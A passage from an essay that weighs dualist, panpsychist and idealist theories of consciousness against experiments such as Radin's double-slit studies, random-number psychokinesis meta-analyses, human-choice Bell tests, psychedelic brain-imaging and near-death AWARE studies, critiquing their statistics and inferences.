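A dualist would say that consciousness is a fundamental property that resists superposition, and that a law connects it to the Q-shape of a physical system. A physicalist could say that consciousness is itself a physical property, such as having a certain Q-shape, and that this property triggers collapse. A basic law about such a complicated property would be unlike any law physicists know, but it would not involve anything non-physical. Chalmers and McQueen accept that experiments cannot distinguish these interpretations if consciousness and its physical counterpart always go together. A dualist and a physicalist who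 use the same equation predict the same values of S.

Chalmers and McQueen give two reasons for preferring the dualist interpretation. It seems natural for a fundamental law to involve a fundamental property, and dualism lets consciousness affect the world, as most people think it does. The first reason will persuade only people who already think consciousness is fundamental. The second matters less than it seems, because a physicalist who identifies consciousness with the Q-shape also lets it affect the world. In both versions, consciousness can only settle which outcome occurs, with the usual Born-rule odds. Creatures that lacked consciousness but whose Q-shapes triggered the same collapses would behave just as people do.

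A positive result could still shift opinion towards dualism, depending on what people expected beforehand. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that consciousness causes collapse if dualism is true, and a 1 percent chance if physicalism is true. If the result is very unlikely without such collapse, it should multiply that person's odds of dualism over physicalism by about ten. That factor comes entirely from the two estimates, which a physicalist who had predicted the result would reject.

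A positive result would also weaken an old argument against dualism. As Chalmers and McQueen observe, many physicists dismiss collapse by consciousness because it seems to require dualism, while many philosophers dismiss dualism because physics seems to leave no role for consciousness. Neither group can rely on the other's reason when the two ideas are considered together. Dualists could point to collapse as a specific physical event that consciousness might cause, though physicalists could still keep causal closure by counting the Q-shape as the physical cause.

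Panpsychists and idealists would gain little from a positive result. Panpsychists who think particles are conscious would have to explain why collapse is noticeable only in systems with a high Φ. Idealists would still have to answer Mørch's point that the superposition is there before any mind interacts with it. Panpsychists and idealists who leave physics unchanged don't expect a positive result. If quantum theory holds at every scale, they and the physicalists who share their physics should expect a noiseless experiment to give 0.83, whether the friend is a photon, QUALL-E or a human.

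## What have experiments on minds and quantum events found?

Experimenters can use ordinary equipment to look for some effects of mind on quantum events, although they can't yet reverse a human observation. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether one person can tell that another has already looked at a radioactive count, whether people can bias a random-number generator by wishing, and whether attention can blur an interference pattern. Some have reported positive results, but no independent team has reliably reproduced one.

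Most of these researchers report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so when there is no effect, about one in twenty tests will still give a significant result, called a false positive. Many researchers also report z, the number of standard errors between the result and the value expected by chance. A z of 2 or −2 corresponds to a p of about 0.05.

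### Can one observer tell that another has looked?

In *Wave-packet reduction as a medium of communication* (1977), Hall, Kim, McElroy and Shimony described an experiment with two counters connected to one radioactive source. One observer either looked at the first counter or looked away. A second observer watched the other counter and tried to tell whether the first observer was looking. The second observer was right half the time, as expected by chance. Hall and his colleagues concluded that the result cast doubt on the idea that consciousness causes collapse.

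But that idea doesn't predict a different result. Suppose an atom has a 30 percent chance of decaying in a given second. If the first observer looks, the state collapses to "decayed" 30 percent of the time, and the second observer sees a count. If the first observer looks away, the state collapses when the second observer looks, again to "decayed" 30 percent of the time. The second observer sees the same mixture of results in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

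In *Does Consciousness Collapse the Wave Function*, Bierman (2003) pointed out that Hall's team tacitly assumed a brain can sense whether a state has collapsed, and that their second counter lagged the first by only a few microseconds, while conscious perception takes a few tenths of a second. In his own version, a radioactive decay triggered a beep after a one-second delay. About half the time, a first observer saw a flash on a screen before the beep. Bierman recorded a second observer's brain waves and compared the responses to beeps with and without a preceding flash.

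Thirty volunteers gave usable data. Bierman compared the brain waves at ten peaks and found significant differences at three. He calculated that the probability of this happening by chance was about 0.01, but his calculation treats the ten peaks as independent. Two of the three came from the same electrodes only 24 milliseconds apart, and he had filtered rapid changes out of the signal, so they probably rose and fell together. Counting them as one gives two significant differences out of nine, with a probability of about 0.07. The observers also sat in adjacent, unshielded rooms, where the first observer's monitor might have given the second a faint cue. Bierman thought this unlikely, but he agreed that his result was too weak to establish such a strong claim.

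*Do Cats Collapse the Wave Function?* (Lucido, 2025) used subliminal priming, in which a digit flashed too briefly for people to notice can still affect how quickly they respond to the next one. Someone deciding whether 7 is odd or even tends to answer faster after a hidden 3 than after a hidden 4. Lucido derived the hidden digits from a Geiger counter placed near uranium ore. The experimenter looked at a third of the digits in advance, a cat was in the room while the counter clicked out another third, and nobody observed the rest. Lucido expected unobserved digits to be odd and even at once, and so to have less effect on response times.

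The table gives the priming effect, which is how much faster people answered when both digits were odd or both were even. It includes two earlier experiments by Lucido that had no cat.

| Experiment | Seen by experimenter | Unobserved | Cat present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 ms | 9 ms | – |
| 2024 | 47 ms | 17 ms | – |
| 2025, spoken answers | 44 ms | 31 ms | 11 ms |
| 2025, keystrokes | 48 ms | 24 ms | 11 ms |

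Lucido concludes that human observation causes collapse, that a cat's does not, and that the results support non-physicalist views. But if cats don't cause collapse, the last two columns describe digits in the same condition. In the experiment with spoken answers, those columns differ by 20 milliseconds, almost as much as the 23-millisecond gap between the digits the experimenter had seen and the average of the other two groups. Something other than collapse can therefore produce gaps of this size. The order of presentation may be responsible. Every run repeated a cycle of nine digits the experimenter had seen, nine unobserved digits and nine from the cat's group, and the priming effect decreased in that order both times. Each of the 2025 experiments had only six participants, and the analysis treated their more than 1,500 responses as independent.

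The physics is also a problem, because the priming effect should be just as large as if someone had looked at the digit beforehand, even if consciousness does cause collapse. Suppose the hidden digit really is in a superposition of 3 and 4 when a participant sees the 7. In the part of the quantum state with the 3, the participant's brain has been primed by the 3 and the answer is fast, while in the part with the 4 the answer is slow. Anyone who later checks the record will therefore find either a 3 with a fast answer or a 4 with a slow one.

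### Can wishing bias a random-number generator?

Random-number generators let researchers collect far more data. A typical device turns radioactive decay or electronic noise into a stream of ones and zeros, and a volunteer tries to produce more ones with their mind. Someone who believes this works expects the probability of a one to be ½ + δ, as with the photon theorist's detectors.

Holger Bösch, Fiona Steinkamp and Emil Boller combined 380 of these studies in *Examining Psychokinesis* (2006). They found a significant but very small overall effect, and small studies tended to report much larger effects than large ones. Selective publication can produce this pattern. Suppose δ is zero and researchers publish only significant results. A study of 1,000 bits needs about 53 percent ones to be significant, while a study of a million bits needs only 50.1 percent. The published 1,000-bit studies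 will therefore report effects about thirty times as large as the published million-bit studies. Bösch and his colleagues simulated selective publication and found that it could in principle explain their results.

Dean Radin, a parapsychologist at the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS) in California, replied with three colleagues that a mind's effect need not be the same size for every bit. If a volunteer's effort shifts the result of a whole session by a fixed number of standard errors, the shift per bit will also be smaller in larger studies. That is possible, but both explanations imply the same pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence for Radin's over the other. He could test his idea by having the same volunteers run sessions of 1,000 bits and of a million bits, and publishing every session.

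Large planned studies are less vulnerable to selective publication, and they have failed to support the hypothesis. A laboratory at Princeton University had reported small shifts in the intended direction over many years. In 2000 it published a joint attempt to reproduce them with two German laboratories. The shifts were again in the intended direction, but about a tenth of the earlier size and not statistically significant.

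Markus Maier, Moritz Dechamps and Markus Pflitsch tested 12,571 people in *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness* (2018). A quantum generator decided whether participants saw pleasant or unpleasant pictures. The analysis gave a Bayes factor of about 10 in favour of participants having no influence on the generator. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio averaged over the possible sizes of an effect, with more weight on sizes that seemed plausible beforehand. Someone who began with even odds on an influence of the expected size should end at about ten to one against it. The result would count less against a theory that predicted a much smaller influence.

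### Can attention blur an interference pattern?

*Consciousness and the double-slit interference pattern* (Radin, Michel and colleagues, 2012) reported six experiments with a laser and two slits in a sealed box. In most of them, a participant sat near the box and followed computer instructions to alternate between trying to influence the beam and relaxing. A camera recorded the pattern, and software calculated R, the strength of the fine stripes that the two slits produce together relative to the broad pattern that each produces alone. Radin and his colleagues predicted that R would fall when people paid attention to the slits. Of two earlier experiments of this type, one at York University found no significant effect and one at Princeton found a borderline effect.

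Across 250 sessions with 137 people, R fell as predicted (z = −4.36). Another 250 sessions with nobody present showed no effect. Most of the evidence came from the fifth experiment (z = −4.48). None of the other five was significant alone, with z-scores from −0.59 to −1.56, but together they give a z of about −2.5.

In the fifth experiment, 20-second periods of attention and relaxation strictly alternated. If R tended to drift upward during a session, it would be slightly lower in each period of attention than in the period of relaxation after it. To check for this, Radin and his colleagues removed the straight-line trend from each session. They reported a correlation of 0.83 between the sessions' z-scores before and after this correction. But if the correction had raised every score by the same amount, the correlation would have been 1 even if the average effect had disappeared. The empty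 sessions are better evidence against drift, although they can't rule out physical effects of having a person nearby.

The sixth experiment shows how flexible analysis can mislead. Radin and his colleagues predicted that people who had meditated for more years would lower R more, but the correlation went the other way. They then tried the height of the stripes' peaks instead of R, which gave a correlation in the predicted direction (p = 0.08). They said they had chosen this measure afterwards and advised caution. A researcher who tries six independent analyses of pure noise has a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of finding at least one significant result.

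Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, researchers deposit a dated record of their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can see which results they predicted.

### The commissioned replication

One of the funders of the 2012 research commissioned Radin to do a larger experiment with the analysis fixed in advance. *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness* (Walleczek and von Stillfried, 2019) reported the results. The experiment had 250 sessions with people and 250 "sham" sessions in an empty room, and Radin didn't know which data were which until the planned analysis was complete. Each trial compared a 30-second attention period with a 30-second relaxation period. The prediction was that the light measure would be lower during attention, whichever period came first.

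Neither predicted effect appeared. In its own later account, *Psychophysical interactions with a double-slit interference pattern* (2021), Radin's group agreed that the planned analysis had found no evidence of an effect.

The two sides disagree about the empty sessions. One of the four types of trial in those sessions showed a significant difference (p = 0.021) of the kind Radin had predicted for sessions with people. Walleczek and von Stillfried took this as a sign that the apparatus or the method produces false effects. Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020) objected, in a commentary of the same title, that the experiment involved eight tests, which gives a 34 percent chance of at least one false positive. In their *Response* (2020), Walleczek and von Stillfried said that no correction was needed because each test had its own prediction and its own data.

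Radin's group is right on this point, because making a separate prediction for each test doesn't make a false positive any less likely. Even counting only the two empty-room tests that could have imitated the predicted effect, the chance of at least one false positive is almost 10 percent. The stray result is therefore weak evidence of a fault. But this does not help Radin's hypothesis, because the effect he predicted for people did not appear.

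Radin's group also pointed to a significant result in the same data for variance (how much the readings fluctuated). Walleczek and von Stillfried replied that Radin had added the variance test years after the planned analysis was complete.

The null result makes an effect as strong as the one in 2012 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a much smaller one. If each period of attention had been as effective as in 2012, the two predicted tests together should have given a z of about 3. But Walleczek and von Stillfried cite a later estimate from Radin's group that attention changes the intensity of the light by only about 0.001 percent. The standard error in one set of 1,250 empty trials was 0.0085 percent, so a change that small would have been too small to detect.

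The experiment took place in 2012 and 2013 but stayed unpublished until 2019. Radin's group says Walleczek asked for the delay. Anyone reviewing the published studies in the meantime would have missed a large null result.

### Later interferometer studies

Radin's group also ran the experiment online for two years, with a computer program in place of a human observer as a control. *Independent re-analysis of alleged mind-matter interaction in double-slit experimental data* (Tremblay, 2019) found that the original statistical test trimmed extreme values in a way that made the p-values too small. With the error fixed, the stripes changed in the predicted direction, but the change was not statistically significant. Tremblay's first analysis also had a trimming error. The journal republished the article with new calculations, and its *Correction* (2021) says that the main conclusions still held.

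The physicist Gabriel Guerrer attempted an independent replication in São Paulo. According to Walleczek and von Stillfried, the planned analysis found no significant effect, but some analyses chosen afterwards did find one. Radin and Delorme, in *Psychophysical Effects on an Interference Pattern in a Double-Slit Optical System*, then reconsidered the prediction that attention shifts the pattern in one direction and looked for a change in its variance. They described this analysis as exploratory. They could provide evidence by predicting a particular change in variance and then finding it in new data.

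Radin and colleagues defend the work as a whole by pointing out that 11 of 28 such experiments had significant results, which they say would happen by chance less than once in ten million times. Their own group ran 16 of the 28. Their calculation assumes a false-positive rate of 5 percent in each experiment. If flexible analysis raised the rate to 25 percent, 11 or more significant results would happen by chance about 7 percent of the time. Nobody knows the true rate, but the analyses fixed in advance in the commissioned study and in Guerrer's found no effect.

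Radin then preregistered a study of his own. In *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference* (Radin, 2025), 47 people with experience in focusing attention each used a custom-made optical device. They watched a signal based on one part of an interference pattern, while the device recorded another part that nobody watched. The combined results supported none of the three preregistered hypotheses, but the researchers' summary on the funder's website, *Psychophysical interactions in an optical diffraction system*, describes the results as partial support.

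In an exploratory analysis, interference in the watched part gradually declined relative to the unwatched part, with a much more striking p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The same analysis found no trend when people weren't watching or when nobody was present. A p-value that small rules out chance if the statistical model is correct, but a laser's successive readings are not independent, and a slow drift can look like thousands of independent readings showing the same trend. Radin himself discusses possible environmental causes. The trend is worth testing in a new preregistered experiment, preferably by an independent laboratory.

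In September 2026, IONS announced an experiment with human and AI observers. *Does the Mind Shape Reality?* (Aroa, 2026) describes a laser beam split into spots, with sensors recording the brightness of two of them. The researchers wanted to know whether a recording can remain undetermined until someone looks at it. Aroa says the experiment suggests that human consciousness may be involved in collapse and may even influence the past.

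Comparing people with an AI makes sense for someone who thinks that people are conscious and the AI isn't. But if opening a recording collapses it according to the Born rule, the average brightness will be the same whether a person or the AI opens it. A real difference would mean that minds change the probabilities, which is a much bigger claim than that minds cause collapse. After the failed predictions of 2025, that claim would need a successful preregistered replication by an independent team.

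### Do human choices change a Bell test?

The physicist Lucien Hardy proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to wish for a result. In a Bell test, two distant stations each receive one particle of an entangled pair and make one of two measurements on it. In the notation used for Wigner's friend, the experimenters calculate

C = ⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ + ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩

If the particles carry definite results for every measurement and nothing passes between the stations, C can't exceed 2. Quantum theory allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have repeatedly measured values above 2.

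The limit of 2 also assumes that the choices of measurement are independent of the particles' hidden properties. If an earlier cause fixed both, the particles could carry opposite results in exactly the runs where the stations would choose A₂ and B₂, and matching results in all the others, making C equal to 4. Physicists usually choose the measurements with random-number generators, but a generator is a physical device, and a sceptic can say that its output was fixed in advance along with the particles.

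Hardy's *Proposal to Use Humans to Switch Settings in a Bell Experiment* (2017) considers what would happen if human minds stood outside physics. Their choices would not share a hidden physical cause with the particles, so C might drop to 2 or below when people chose the measurements. Hardy suggested placing about 100 people at each of two stations about 100 kilometres apart and using their brain signals to switch the measurements. Light crosses that distance in a third of a millisecond, so a choice at one station must affect the measurement there within that time. The experiment needs many people because few brain signals will change at the right moment. Hardy thought a departure from quantum theory was very unlikely but important enough to look for.

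On 30 November 2016, about 100,000 people took part in the BIG Bell Test by playing an online game in which they entered unpredictable ones and zeros. Laboratories on five continents used their 97 million choices to set the measurements in 13 experiments. *Challenging Local Realism with Human Choices* (2018) reports that the results strongly contradicted local realism, the view that particles have definite properties and influence each other no faster than light.

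This rules out a simple version of Hardy's idea, in which C falls to 2 whenever a human has chosen the measurements, but not the version he proposed to test. The players' choices travelled over the internet before the laboratories used them, so an ordinary signal had plenty of time to carry them to both stations, and a hidden mechanism could have adjusted the particles accordingly. The BIG Bell Test also didn't test whether wishing affects the particles, since the players were not trying to influence them.

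If someone carried out Hardy's experiment and C dropped to 2 only when people chose the measurement settings, that would be strong evidence for minds outside physics. A value of 2.83 would be evidence against the view of dualists who had predicted a drop. Russellian panpsychists and realist idealists, who think minds follow physical law, expect 2.83 just as physicalists do.

### Did any mind-first view predict these effects?

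Radin and colleagues based their 2012 prediction on panpsychism. They assumed that some aspect of consciousness is a basic feature of reality, and that people can alter this aspect through attention and intention, even in a box two metres away. Panpsychists are committed only to something like the first assumption. Roelofs accepts the first but rejects telepathy, and an interactionist dualist could accept the second without the first. A null result counts against the two assumptions together, so a panpsychist can give up the second in response.

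The theory that consciousness causes collapse doesn't predict the interferometer effect either. In Chalmers and McQueen's version, a superposition collapses when it involves different experiences. A participant sitting beside a sealed metal case has the same experience whichever slit a photon goes through, so nothing triggers a collapse at the slits. The stripes would blur only if participants could sense the photons' paths through the case. If they could do this for one photon in 100,000, the stripes would lose about 0.001 percent of their contrast.

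These null results therefore barely change the odds between panpsychism and physicalism. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2 percent chance that attention blurs interference if panpsychism is true and a 1 percent chance if physicalism is true. A perfect experiment that found no blurring would multiply the odds for panpsychism by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The results also count little against Strømme's theory, which doesn't specify the size of its effects. They count most against claims that specify a size, such as the claim that attention has an effect as strong as the one Radin reported in 2012.

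## Do mind-first views predict anything different about brains?

Bernardo Kastrup, a philosopher and computer engineer, thinks brain scans already provide evidence for idealism. He argues that people on psychedelic drugs have much richer experiences while their brains become less active, and that idealists can explain this better than physicalists. Unlike Radin's argument, his doesn't require minds to affect laboratory equipment.

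### Analytic idealism

Kastrup's analytic idealism is a form of cosmic idealism. In *The Universe in Consciousness* (Kastrup, 2018), he proposes that only one mind exists and that every living thing is a part of it that has become cut off from the rest. He models this separation on dissociation, in which some of a person's thoughts and memories can no longer call up others. In the most severe form, dissociative identity disorder, one person has several distinct personalities, known as alters. Kastrup thinks people, cats and amoebae are alters of the cosmic mind.

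The contents of one alter can't evoke those of another, but they can still affect them, just as a buried feeling can still change how someone behaves. Kastrup uses this kind of influence to explain perception. Thoughts in the surrounding cosmic mind affect an alter at its boundary, and the alter experiences them as rocks and trees. Another alter in the surroundings appears as a living body. So on his view, brain activity is part of what a person's experiences look like from outside, and it doesn't produce them.

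Kastrup argues that dissociation is powerful enough for this, citing a German woman who had some blind alters and some sighted ones. When a blind alter was in control, her eyes were open but her brain waves lacked the usual response to seeing. He also cites a study in which brain scans of patients with the disorder differed from those of actors imitating it. Both findings are evidence that dissociation is real and has physical signs. Physicalists would expect that too, because they think dissociation is something a brain does. Neither finding is evidence about whether a universe could dissociate.

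Kastrup expects no new physics and says the existing equations can be carried over to cosmic consciousness with "no loss of predictive power". In *On the Plausibility of Idealism* (Kastrup, 2017), he adds that brain activity must correlate with experience because it is how experience appears, and an appearance must correlate with what it is an appearance of. He can also accept that drugs and injuries change experience. On his view, a surgeon's knife is the appearance of something mental outside the patient, and that mental thing disrupts the patient's mind much as a thought can disrupt an emotion.

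So far, a neuroscientist would expect the same scans whether Kastrup was right or wrong. Kastrup draws one conclusion that physicalists don't, which is that death ends the dissociation but not consciousness itself. Nobody can check that from outside, so he looks for cases in which the dissociation weakens while the person is alive to describe it.

### The brain as a filter

In the Scientific American article *Misreporting and Confirmation Bias in Psychedelic Research*, Kastrup and Edward Kelly, a researcher at the University of Virginia, connect this idea with an older one. The philosopher Henri Bergson and the novelist Aldous Huxley thought the brain limits consciousness to what a creature needs for everyday life. Huxley called the brain a "reducing valve" on a wider "mind at large". If this view is right, some kinds of interference with the brain should expand experience.

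The neuroscientist Sam Harris objected that a few hammer blows to the head should then turn anyone into a spiritual genius. Kastrup replied in Scientific American's *Transcending the Brain* that some brain injuries do have effects like this. Doctors have described patients who developed artistic skills after a stroke, a bullet wound or the onset of dementia. In a study of more than a hundred Vietnam veterans, those with damage to the frontal and parietal lobes were more likely to report mystical experiences. In another study, patients scored higher on self-transcendence (a sense of being part of something larger than oneself) after surgery for brain tumours.

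Many physicalists would expect some of these cases, because much of the brain's wiring suppresses activity in other parts. Damage to an inhibitory circuit can release activity elsewhere, an effect called disinhibition. Kastrup doubts that it can explain the visions people report after fainting or strangulation, because a lack of oxygen affects the whole brain. But cells don't all fail at the same time, and some inhibitory neurons may fail early because they fire very fast and use a lot of energy.

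The location of the damage also matters. Neurospirituality Lab's *Scientists map the brain network behind self-transcendence* (2026) announced a Harvard study that used surgical lesions to link self-transcendence to a particular brain circuit. A physicalist could say that this circuit helps build the ordinary sense of self, so disrupting it weakens that sense, while a filter theorist could say that the circuit is part of the valve. To get evidence for the valve, the filter theorist would have to say in advance which circuits belong to it and which injuries should expand experience.

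Kastrup makes the filter view harder to test by explaining why most brain injuries don't lead to reports of expanded experience. He says damage often destroys the memory or language a patient would need to report one, and that a person in a vegetative state might have a very rich inner life. This could be true, but it means that a patient who reports nothing doesn't count as evidence against the filter view.

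### What psychedelics do to brain activity

The best-known experiment in this debate is *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies* (Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues, 2012). Fifteen volunteers received 2 milligrams of psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, through a vein. The scanner measured blood flow, which usually rises where neurons are more active. According to *The entropic brain*, a later article from the same team, blood flow fell in parts of the cortex that combine information and in hubs such as the thalamus, and did not rise anywhere. Scans of fifteen more volunteers, using the more common fMRI method based on blood oxygen, gave a similar result.

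The neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote at the time, in *This is Your Brain on Drugs*, that it was "utterly unclear" why such a state should have mind-expanding effects.

Blood flow is an indirect measure of brain activity, so researchers also used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons. *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* describes a study of 15 men in which psilocybin weakened brain rhythms in association areas, between 1 and 50 cycles per second at the back of the brain and between 8 and 100 at the front. In 2016 Carhart-Harris and colleagues gave LSD to 20 volunteers. The rhythms weakened again, but this time blood flow rose modestly in the visual cortex, and it rose more in people who reported stronger visual hallucinations.

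In *What Neuroimaging of the Psychedelic State Tells Us about the Mind-Body Problem* (Kastrup, 2016), Kastrup argues roughly as follows:

1. A richer experience contains more information, because the person can tell more things apart in it.
2. If physicalism is true, an experience consists of certain brain processes, so those processes must contain more information as well.
3. To contain more information, they have to change state more often or involve more cells, which takes more metabolism.
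4. Psychedelics make experience much richer, but scanners have found no matching increase in activity.

Kastrup grants that activity in the whole brain could fall even if physicalism is true, because unconscious processes might slow down more than the conscious ones speed up. But he thinks a scanner should then detect local increases. He finds it implausible that an unconscious process would slow down right beside each of these increases and hide it. He also considers whether the brain might be computing a psychedelic trip all the time, with the drug only making it conscious, and replies that evolution would not have favoured such a waste of energy. He claims only that physicalists have trouble explaining the scans, not that the scans refute physicalism.

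### Why less measured activity can mean more information

The third step of the argument is wrong, because a group of brain cells can carry more information while firing less and changing state less often. If ten cells always fire together, in a random half of all time steps, then on average five are firing at any step and five switch on or off between one step and the next. The group has only two possible patterns, all on or all off, so it carries 1 bit of information per step. If each cell instead fires independently 30 percent of the time, then on average only three are firing and 4.2 switch between steps, but the group carries about 8.8 bits per step, almost nine times as much.

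The fourth step also assumes that weaker MEG rhythms mean less neural activity, which may not be true. MEG detects the combined field of many neurons. If 10,000 neurons each contribute one unit in sync, the total is 10,000 units. If their timing is random, most contributions cancel and the total is typically about 100. Power is proportional to the square of the total, so it falls by a factor of about 10,000 even though every neuron is as active as before. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when someone opens their eyes, as a strong rhythm at the back of the head weakens while the visual cortex starts processing what they see.

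Blood flow has a different weakness because psychedelics may act directly on blood vessels. The LSD researchers warned about this themselves. *The fix is worse than the problem* (Kastrup, 2018) quotes their warning to discount the rise in blood flow in the visual cortex. But the warning applies equally to the fall in blood flow under psilocybin, which was the original evidence for Kastrup's argument.

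Kastrup's argument is about metabolism, which positron emission tomography (PET) measures more directly than fMRI by tracking how much glucose brain tissue takes up. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* reports that early studies using PET and a related method found that psilocybin and mescaline increased activity in frontal areas. It suggests that the conflict with fMRI results may arise because the older methods average over much longer periods. It also lists a study of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, in which activity in the primary visual cortex rose while people imagined pictures. Kastrup's claim in *Brain noise doesn't explain consciousness* that psychedelics don't increase activity anywhere in the brain beyond measurement error is therefore too strong.

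Neuroscientists have also proposed how a drug that excites neurons could reduce overall activity. According to *Restructuring consciousness*, psychedelics excite cells in a deep layer of the cortex, and feedback from these cells mostly inhibits other cells.

Kastrup's best remaining argument is that scanners pick up clear signs of activity when a sleeping person dreams of something as dull as a bronze statue, so they should also pick up a psychedelic vision. But the dream is compared with sleep, while the vision is compared with the brain activity of someone who is awake and already having experiences. Also, in the dream study he cites, researchers trained a program on the brain activity of people looking at pictures and then used it to recognise similar patterns during sleep. They didn't measure how much activity there was. Researchers could try the same method with psychedelic visions.

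### More varied and less synchronised brains

If richness depends on how many states a brain passes through, researchers should look for variety in its activity. In *What Psychedelic Research Can and Cannot Tell Us about Consciousness*, published in Scientific American, Anil Seth, Carhart-Harris and four colleagues describe a study that used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how hard a signal is to compress. A computer can shorten "01010101" to "01 four times" but can't shorten an irregular string much. MEG signals became harder to compress under LSD, psilocybin and ketamine. Earlier studies had found that signals became easier to compress in dreamless sleep and anaesthesia.

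Kastrup replies that the changes were tiny and that the measure captures noise. Television static is very hard to compress, but nobody would call it rich. He is right that signal diversity can't be the whole explanation. But a film in which a lot happens is also harder to compress than a shot of a blank wall, so a physicalist should expect a varied experience to come with a varied signal. The small size of the changes doesn't mean much, because nobody knows how much a compression score should change for a given change in experience.

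*Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain* (Siegel, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger change. The main analysis covered six people, each scanned about 18 times before, during and after a 25-milligram dose of psilocybin and, on another day, a dose of the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin). The researchers measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. On a scale where the normal difference between two days is 1, methylphenidate produced a change of 1.10 and psilocybin a change of 3.52, about the same as the difference between two people's brains (3.53).

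Most of the change in connectivity came from brain areas becoming less synchronized. Siegel and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0 if every point in the brain follows the same time course and 1 if all of them are independent. Psilocybin raised the score by about 0.05. Larger connectivity changes also went with higher scores on a questionnaire about mystical experiences, and across 16 drug sessions the size of the change accounted for 81 percent of the variation in those scores. Six of the sessions used methylphenidate, a stimulant, so part of that figure reflects the difference between a psychedelic and a stimulant.

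In 2018, Kastrup and Kelly wrote of a "formidable chasm" between the richness of psychedelic experience and the modest changes researchers had seen in the brain. A change as large as the difference between two people is not modest, but it is a correlation and doesn't yet explain why people see what they see. *Exploring psychedelic-assisted therapy in the treatment of functional seizures* also notes that the specific changes between brain networks have overlapped poorly across studies, and that some changes within networks also occur with other drugs.

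### Does idealism forbid the opposite result?

Seth and his colleagues say brain studies are "entirely irrelevant" to whether materialism is true. Kastrup answers that metaphysics has to make sense of what scientists find, so their findings must be relevant. A finding is relevant only if it is more probable under one view than under another.

Kastrup's idealism allows psilocybin to either raise or lower blood flow in the brain. If blood flow had risen all over the brain, he could have said that brain activity is what experience looks like from outside, so a richer experience looks like more activity. It fell, and he could say that the drug had weakened the dissociation. Someone who knew only his theory in 2011 might have given a decrease a probability of 0.5. If physicalists had given it 0.2, the likelihood ratio would be 2.5 in favour of idealism, which would move someone from odds of 100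 to 1 against idealism to 40 to 1 against. The calculation would also have to include the older findings on glucose and the later ones on synchrony, and physicalists can easily explain both.

Kastrup's theory could gain more support from the evidence if it ruled out some possible results. Huxley made a specific, risky claim of this kind in *The Doors of Perception* (1954). He suggested that mescaline opens the valve by interfering with the enzymes that control the brain's supply of glucose, so that a brain short of sugar restricts the mind less. Early scans of people on mescaline and psilocybin count against this idea. A filter theorist can still say that the valve depends on synchrony instead of sugar. The theory would then fit the 2024 results, but a physicalist who thinks synchrony maintains the ordinary sense of self would expect the same results.

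### Near-death experiences

Some people who survive a cardiac arrest remember leaving their bodies, reviewing their lives or meeting a loving presence. Kastrup counts these memories as further evidence for his view, since the heart has stopped and the brain is barely working. But a patient who wakes with such a memory can't say whether the experience happened while the brain was silent, as it was failing or as it recovered. Chest compressions also push some blood to the brain.

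Researchers can avoid relying on the patient's sense of time by hiding a target. If a patient who reports floating near the ceiling can describe a picture that was visible only from there, the information can't have come through the eyes. Sam Parnia, a critical-care doctor, led the first large study of this kind, AWARE, published in 2014. His team put up shelves in 15 hospitals, with pictures facing the ceiling. The study recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests, but only two survivors could describe in detail seeing and hearing events from their resuscitation, and both had been in areas without a shelf. One survivor's account matched the records.

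AWARE II, published in 2023, covered 567 cardiac arrests at 25 hospitals in the United States and Britain. Teams brought each patient a tablet that displayed pictures and headphones that played the names of three fruits, to test whether patients could later identify them. Fifty-three patients survived, and 28 were well enough to be interviewed. Eleven of these had some memory or perception that suggested consciousness, and six described what Parnia calls a recalled experience of death. Nobody identified the picture, and one person named the fruits.

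The patient's memory of the fruit names is not evidence of a mind outside the body, because the sound went into the patient's ears. As late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, some patients' brain waves also showed rhythms that are normal in conscious people, so the brain can still be active after the heart stops. The researchers could not match those rhythms to any patient's remembered experience.

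The missed picture is weak evidence too. Suppose a theorist thinks that half of all people with such experiences see the room from above, and that one in five of those would notice and remember a tablet. If the picture was in place for all six patients, each would have had a 10 percent chance of identifying it, and the probability that none would is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. If nobody can see from outside the body, that probability is essentially 100 percent. The result therefore cuts the odds on the theory by about half. With 60 such patients and no hits, the odds would fall by a factor of more than 500.

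A series of well-controlled hits would be very hard for physicalists to explain. But it would not be evidence for idealism in particular, because dualists who think souls can leave bodies would also expect hits. It isn't clear that Kastrup should expect hits at all. In his theory, the sense organs are what an alter's boundary looks like, and perception happens at that boundary, so he would need to explain how a mind that was no longer using its eyes could see a tablet from near the ceiling.

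### Koch's turn towards idealism

Koch, who was surprised by the psilocybin result in 2012, has since moved towards Kastrup's view. He spent decades looking for the brain activity that goes with consciousness, first with Francis Crick and later with Tononi, who developed IIT. In 2023 he lost a 25-year-old bet with Chalmers that researchers would have found it by then. ScienceAlert reports that he presented his doubts about physicalism at a symposium in Porto in April 2026. It also reports that he takes up analytic idealism in an unpublished essay, which argues that the brain filters or shapes consciousness rather than produces it.

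Koch's reasons are largely personal. In a September interview (*Christof Koch*, Beshara Magazine, 2026), he describes losing his sense of self and time and becoming certain that only pure consciousness truly exists. He doesn't present this as scientific evidence, and he grants that he could be deluding himself. A physicalist would expect a brain in an unusual state to produce feelings of certainty as well as strange sights, so the experience shouldn't persuade anyone who hasn't had it.

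Koch says the search for the footprints of consciousness in the brain is the same whether the researcher is a physicalist, a dualist or an idealist. He also accepts that analytic idealism is a metaphysical framework, not an established scientific theory. He writes that "the most important task for the future" is to turn these insights into "empirically testable hypotheses", but he has not yet published one.

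### Orch OR

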